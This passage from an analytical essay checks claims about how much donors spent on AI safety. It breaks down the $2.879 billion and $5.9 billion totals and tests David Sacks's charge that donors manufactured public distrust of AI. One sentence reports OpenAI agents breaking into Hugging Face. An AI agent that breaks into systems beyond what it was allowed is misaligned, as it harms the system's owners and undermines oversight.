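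The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the half-billion dollars could have saved 100,000 lives if donors had spent it on malaria, which works out at $5,000 a life. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) estimates that more than $1 billion for GiveWell's recommended charities saved over 100,000 lives, or roughly $10,000 each, though some of that money also paid for benefits other than preventing deaths. At $10,000 a life, half a billion dollars would have saved about 50,000 people. Pinker's objection still holds, since that is a very large loss if the AI grants achieved nothing, but the funding total doesn't show whether they did.

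### Taking the $2.879 billion apart

Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 total has five parts, of which Coefficient Giving's $2.034 billion is by far the largest. She attached cautions to the total and left out a further $868.4 million, which would have raised it to about $3.75 billion. Her figure for FLI and its affiliates is $486.2 million, so she seems to have stopped using the $665 million valuation.

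A large part of the total appears to be money for 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* quotes an analysis that found $336 million in AI safety grants, or 12 per cent of about $2.8 billion across all causes. Adding the funder's official $168 million for 2024 and the roughly $400 million in its public lists for 2025 gives $904 million. The remaining $1.13 billion is close to what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI in 2026. However, Longterm Wiki dates the $336 million to 2017–2024. If that figure already includes 2024, and the official $351 million is the better figure for 2025, the total by the end of 2025 was only $687 million. The $904 million total is more likely, because Campos and Schiff put the grants at $330 million by 2023.

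SFF's rounds from 2019 to 2025 total $146 million. Its 2026 main round brings that to $210 million, close to Weiss-Blatt's $216 million. About $29 million of the 2026 round was Moskovitz's money, which may also be counted under Coefficient Giving. Excluding 2026, SFF's part is $163 million with the Initiative Committee's 2024 grants, or $136 million without them if nobody claimed the 2025 matching pledges.

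For Schmidt Sciences, the $30 million equals a $10 million programme in 2025 plus the $20 million that the outside count expected for 2026. Macroscopic's figure is harder to check. The roughly $30 million it gave in 2025 and the $100 million it planned for 2026 add up to more than the $112.4 million in Weiss-Blatt's total, so she can't have counted both in full. Macroscopic's giving up to the end of 2025 could be anywhere from $30 million to the full $112.4 million.

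FLI's part seems to count the same money more than once. FLI's accounts imply $430.3 million in grants from 2021 to 2025, and the Lightcone Foundation's known grants come to $56.0 million, for a sum of $486.3 million, almost exactly the published figure. The match could be chance, but if it isn't, the total includes $187.6 million that FLI sent to two affiliates and $25.3 million that the Lightcone Foundation sent back. Removing those transfers leaves $273 million. FLI's other 2022 grants came to about $185 million, and most of their recipients do not appear in the lists described earlier. If those grants also went to affiliates, only $88 million is left.

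| Part | Published, in millions | To the end of 2025, low | To the end of 2025, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $2,034.0 | $687 | $904 |
| FLI and affiliates | $486.2 | $88 | $273 |
| SFF | $216.0 | $136 | $163 |
| Macroscopic | $112.4 | $30 | $112 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $30.0 | $10 | $10 |
| Total | $2,878.6 | $951 | $1,462 |

Without 2026 money and transfers between affiliates, the total is between about $1.0 billion and $1.5 billion, or a third to a half of the published figure. If the FLI figure covers only grants, both ends of the range should rise by the $44.7 million that FLI spent on its own work. A fuller count would also add Longview's giving, roughly $90 million in 2024 and 2025, and the part of the Future Fund's awards that AI projects received and kept. Some of the money in the range paid for biosecurity or other causes, and removing it would lower the total.

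The published total is probably a few months premature rather than wildly inflated. Funders had already committed some of the 2026 money by October, including $352 million from Coefficient Giving in August alone. If the outside count's forecasts for 2026 hold, the cumulative total will reach between $2.8 billion and $3.3 billion by the end of the year, minus any money counted under two funders. But readers who want to know what money could have affected AI policy in 2023 or public opinion in 2025 need the smaller figures, because a grant promised in 2026 can't have influenced either.

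### The Bull Moose Project's $5.9 billion

The Bull Moose total has a much bigger problem with scope. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* describes $5.9 billion "deployed" by effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic, plus $37.8 billion in pledges. It includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving. The encyclopaedia article *Coefficient Giving* puts the organisation's giving to all causes, including global health, scientific research and farm animal welfare, at just over $4 billion by June 2025. The $3.9 billion is nearly all of that, so it almost certainly includes grants for malaria nets and farm animal welfare campaigns.

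By the estimate above, at most $904 million of the $3.9 billion was for AI by the end of 2025. The remaining $3.0 billion or more, which is at least half of the Bull Moose total, was for other causes. More than $1 billion of that went to GiveWell's recommendations, including $22 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and $3 million for treating malnutrition in Somalia. Updating the total using the same method would include even more non-AI funding, because Coefficient Giving has since announced another $212 million for bed nets and raised its 2026 allocation for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion.

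The description of the money also changed as the figure spread. The summary described the money as "deployed" and put political giving at $611 million. Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, wrote that the groups had spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", although the group's own figures put political giving at about a tenth of that. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) then cited the total, which included spending on bed nets in Congo, to support the claim that the movement had poured billions into shaping the debate about AI.

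The often-quoted 99.8 per cent share for Democrats has the same problem. The summary applies it to the whole $611 million, while Buzzetti applies it to donations by a narrower group, Anthropic's founders, board and employees. The $611 million includes donations by Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, large Democratic donors whose fortunes come from LinkedIn and Netflix.

According to Pixel Envy, the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which President Trump's former chief of staff oversees and to which Trump gave $1 million. The group treats links of this kind as damning in others, though its own links don't make the arithmetic wrong.

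Pirate Wires (2026) published another large total, $1.25 billion from six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism in 2025. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes that year, so most of this total also seems to be its general giving. The outside count of AI safety funding for 2025 is less than half as large.

### Sacks's claim that donors manufactured distrust

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the most prominent use of these totals. In November 2025 he argued on X that public distrust of AI was not organic and that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to create it. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research by Weiss-Blatt, which traces hundreds of groups to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. Weiss-Blatt called the result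 a top-down movement, not a grassroots one.

Open Philanthropy replied that AI could bring enormous benefits but also posed "some unprecedented risks — a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". It said it funded nonpartisan work to manage those risks, and that much of its other giving supported scientific and technological progress. This answers the charge that it opposes technology, but does not address Sacks's main claim that the money changed public opinion.

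The $1 billion is a poor measure of spending on a publicity campaign. It appears to include all $665 million of Buterin's gift, but FLI had spent only about $25 million on its own staff, publicity and other running costs by the end of 2024. Much of the rest of the total paid for technical research and training. Nobody has published a total for public persuasion alone, which Sacks would have needed to support his claim.

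Sacks's other evidence was a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The two countries differ in so many ways, including their news media and recent economic growth, that the gap is weak evidence about philanthropy's influence. Other rich democracies are a better comparison. Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index* gives the same figures for China and the United States, along with 40 per cent for Canada and 36 per cent for the Netherlands. Effective altruist donors have spent far less in Canada and the Netherlands than in the United States, although American news and social media reach both countries. The American figure had also risen by four points since 2022, whereas it should have fallen if the campaign was working.

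The timing also counts against the claim. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade trying to persuade elite institutions, and only recently began paying video creators to reach the general public. Elite opinion can reach the public through the press, so the earlier money may have had some effect. But grants to think tanks and alignment researchers would be an odd way to turn ordinary Americans against AI.

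Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not about the extinction scenarios that interest the billionaires. The Seismic Foundation's research supports him, as existential risk came last among the public's concerns. If donors' money had created the public's fear, people would presumably worry more about the risks those donors care about. But donors have also paid for Tarbell fellows' reporting on everyday harms, which complicates this argument.

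Adelstein's description also became less accurate in September 2026, when extinction became a widely discussed topic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions learned that leading researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Fortune saw little new in the argument and attributed the difference to reach and a changed political climate.

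Safety funding had grown a lot between the two posts, which fits Sacks's theory. But AI systems had also become more capable, and by September the public had heard about OpenAI agents breaking into Hugging Face. The two view counts can't separate these causes. Trump administration officials nonetheless kept attacking effective altruism for promoting "doom". Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics replied that the attacks distracted from growing public concern.

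News organisations also have their own reasons to publish frightening stories. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a study of British coverage in early 2023, in which only 13 per cent of headlines were about positive uses of AI. In the same article, Matthew Hutson explains that people naturally engage more with threatening news. Weiss-Blatt's history of 2023 supports this explanation. She calls a reporter's disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot a turning point, after which newspapers competed for alarming headlines. Her account does not suggest that a donor paid for that story. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) blames the donors, but she also blames the media for presenting weak claims about AI risk as equal to strong ones.

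### Researchers who were worried before the money arrived

Concern among researchers is harder to attribute to donors. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Seventy-two per cent wanted safety research given higher priority.

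Alexander was answering a different accusation, that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their share prices or to get rules that shut out competitors. Academics' independence from the companies is good evidence against that. It is weaker evidence against Sacks's claim, because donors had spent years funding workshops, fellowships and university laboratories, and those who answered the survey may have been more worried than those who didn't. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, has also received Open Philanthropy grants. Still, anyone who thinks donors created these opinions has to explain how they persuaded so many specialists, most of whom never received a grant.

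Alexander cites a record of Dario Amodei debating the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry. Open Philanthropy did not begin funding AI safety until 2015. The field already had some donors, because Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity that relied on donations. But the sums were small by later standards, since the entire field was still spending only about $9 million four years after the debate.

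Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both began campaigning about the danger in 2023. SFF's committee gave $4 million to Mila, Bengio's institute, in 2024, after he had publicly changed his mind. Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, had strong financial reasons to stay quiet. Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

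These people's sincerity doesn't show that money had no effect. Donors can make a real concern more visible by paying for its supporters' research, travel, press officers and videos. Most of the public evidence fits this explanation better than the idea that donors entirely manufactured the concern or that it spread entirely on its own. Advocacy charities of every kind also try to make concerns more visible in this way.

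### One campaign with a donor in its past

Humans First, a conservative group that wants the government to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release, is a useful test of the "astroturf" charge that rich interests have disguised a campaign as a grassroots one. The Washington Examiner traced the group to a project set up by the Center for AI Safety, and noted that Open Philanthropy was an early funder of the center. The publisher of The Dossier accused the group's backers of repackaging an old product to sell regulation to conservatives.

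Amy Kremer, the longtime Trump ally who leads Humans First, replied that Moskovitz had not given the center money for several years and that Humans First had become separate before she joined. The grant records broadly support her first point, because the center's last known Good Ventures grant was the exit grant of October 2023. Humans First did begin with donor funding, but more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed its letter in May 2026, and Kremer said her own concern came from stories of chatbots manipulating children. Neither she nor Bannon seems likely to take direction from a Democratic donor. Funding records can show who helped start an organisation, but they are much weaker evidence of why people later joined it.

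### Why a large total fits both stories

Wealthy people who wanted to create a false alarm would spend a lot of money, and so would wealthy people who believed that the danger was real. Suppose a reader thinks the two explanations equally likely. Suppose also that there was a 90 per cent chance of donors spending at least $1 billion by now if they were manufacturing concern, and an 80 per cent chance if they were responding to it. Learning that they did spend $1 billion raises the probability of manufacture from 50 per cent to

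0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 53 per cent.

The two starting figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever both explanations predict heavy spending.

A small total would not clear the donors either, because modest spending can buy influence. The Center for AI Safety spent only $816,760 in 2022, and its one-sentence statement in May 2023 got coverage around the world. Some of the largest sums in the totals, such as FLI's endowment, had bought almost nothing. Critics such as Williams can cite the same money to argue that the movement is too close to AI companies, the reverse of what Sacks argued.

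Researchers could tell the explanations apart only by linking particular spending to particular changes in opinion. The 2026 midterms offer one chance, because the AI super PACs advertised heavily in some districts and not in others. Researchers could compare how views of AI changed in similar districts with and without Public First's advertisements, though many of them did not mention AI. Sponsored videos would allow a cleaner test. If ControlAI or FLI showed a video to a random half of a sample and questioned everyone again a few months later, the difference between the halves would measure how much the video had changed opinion. Dividing the cost by that difference would give a cost per changed mind, which could be compared with the roughly $1 billion that Sacks blames for the country's distrust.
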